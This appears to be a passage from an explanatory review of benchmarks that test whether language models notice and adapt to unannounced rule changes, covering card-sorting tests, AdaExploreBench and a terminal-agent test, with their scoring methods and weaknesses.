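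Two of them use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists developed for people. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number, is told only whether each match is right, and has to notice when the rule changes. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave models an example of each possible rule and told them that the rule would change. The models were much less accurate than people, and their accuracy under a rule didn't improve as they spent more turns on it. This is reasonable evidence that those models, which are now old, made poor use of feedback. It is weaker evidence about novelty, because the models had seen every rule and expected a change, so they only had to find out when the rule changed and which one replaced it.

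*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) counts the guesses a model needs to complete a rule by making five correct matches in a row. In the easy version, each of three rules comes up twice. When the colour rule returns, it is a change from the previous rule but is no longer new to the model. The count also includes the first guess after a switch, which a player who follows the evidence will usually get wrong because the feedback so far still supports the old rule. Some versions include ambiguous cards, presumably ones on which two rules give the same match. Feedback on such a card doesn't show which of the two rules applies, so the player briefly can't observe the change.

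The test in *EvoBelief* (2026) resembles the NovGrid experiment. The agent has to unlock a door in each of 40 games. A blue key works in the first 20 games and a green one in the rest, and the switch is unannounced. A red key matches the door's colour but never opens it. The paper's agent writes down rules about its world, drops them when the evidence contradicts them, and experiments again. It solved most games both before and after the switch. A developer who knew that the switch always comes after game 20 could build that timing into an agent. This is one reason Pinto and colleagues vary the number of ordinary tasks and conceal it.

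*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) scores what the model believes as well as what it does. In each episode, the model sees cases from a field such as finance or healthcare, each with several measured quantities, and picks one of four actions that range from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which quantities matter, in which direction, and therefore which action is best. The model can also invent cases and see how well each action would do. At some point the rule changes without notice. A different quantity replaces one that mattered, and the effect of another reverses.

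The action score gives partial credit for near misses and runs from zero for random choices to 100 for the best ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of eight models, at 67.3. Six of the models did clearly better than chance before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points on the first batch of cases after it, and by the end were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In a control run without the change, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points, which helps separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of learning a rule at all.

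To score recognition, Wang and colleagues ask the model which quantities matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. They then compare the differences between the two reports with what really changed. Suppose we count the true change as three items: one quantity dropped, one added and one reversed. If a model's reports differ only by the dropped and the added quantity, its precision is 1 because both differences are correct, and its recall is 0.67 because it misses the reversal. The score combines these as 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.8. The best model averaged 63.7 per cent, and GPT-6 Luna averaged 10.0 per cent.

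Wang and colleagues score the model's answer against the truth about the environment, but they derive that answer by comparing two reports of what the model knows. If a model overlooks a relevant quantity before the change and discovers it later, its reports differ even though that quantity mattered all along, and the scoring counts this as a mistaken claim of change. The model may only have described the rule as it understood it each time, without claiming that anything had changed. They collect only one report in episodes without a change, so those episodes can't show how often models would appear to report changes that never happened.

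In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test agents that work by typing commands to a computer. They say that novelty is relative to the agent and the task, so they base each change on a solution that GPT-5.5 has already found. Their software looks for a condition that the solution depends on, such as permission to write files in a certain folder, and alters the computer so that the condition no longer holds. It keeps the change only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds. The instructions and the check on the result stay the same.

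All seven models in the test face changes derived from GPT-5.5's assumptions, which the other models may not share. For example, an agent that always checks whether it can write to a folder doesn't assume that it can. Singh and colleagues partly address this by examining the other models' runs. Between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of runs used the altered component, and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by going around it. So the changes were relevant to nearly all the models' strategies, but this doesn't show that the models didn't expect them.

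The score is the *adaptation gap*, the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones. On the easiest set of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent, a gap of 30.7 points. The gap alone can mislead. After ordinary training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on the changed tasks, but its gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points because it improved much more on the original ones.

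Singh and colleagues also run a third version of each task, in which the instructions describe the change but not how to deal with it. If a model succeeds on 90 per cent of the original tasks, 60 per cent of the changed ones and 81 per cent when told about the change, the description recovers 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70 per cent. The average recovery in the experiment was 71.7 per cent. This version measures how much a model loses by not knowing about the change, and testers can run it on a model whose training data they can't inspect. A model that already expected the change should do about as well without the description as with it. So should a model that can't cope with the change even when told about it, but it would do badly in both versions.
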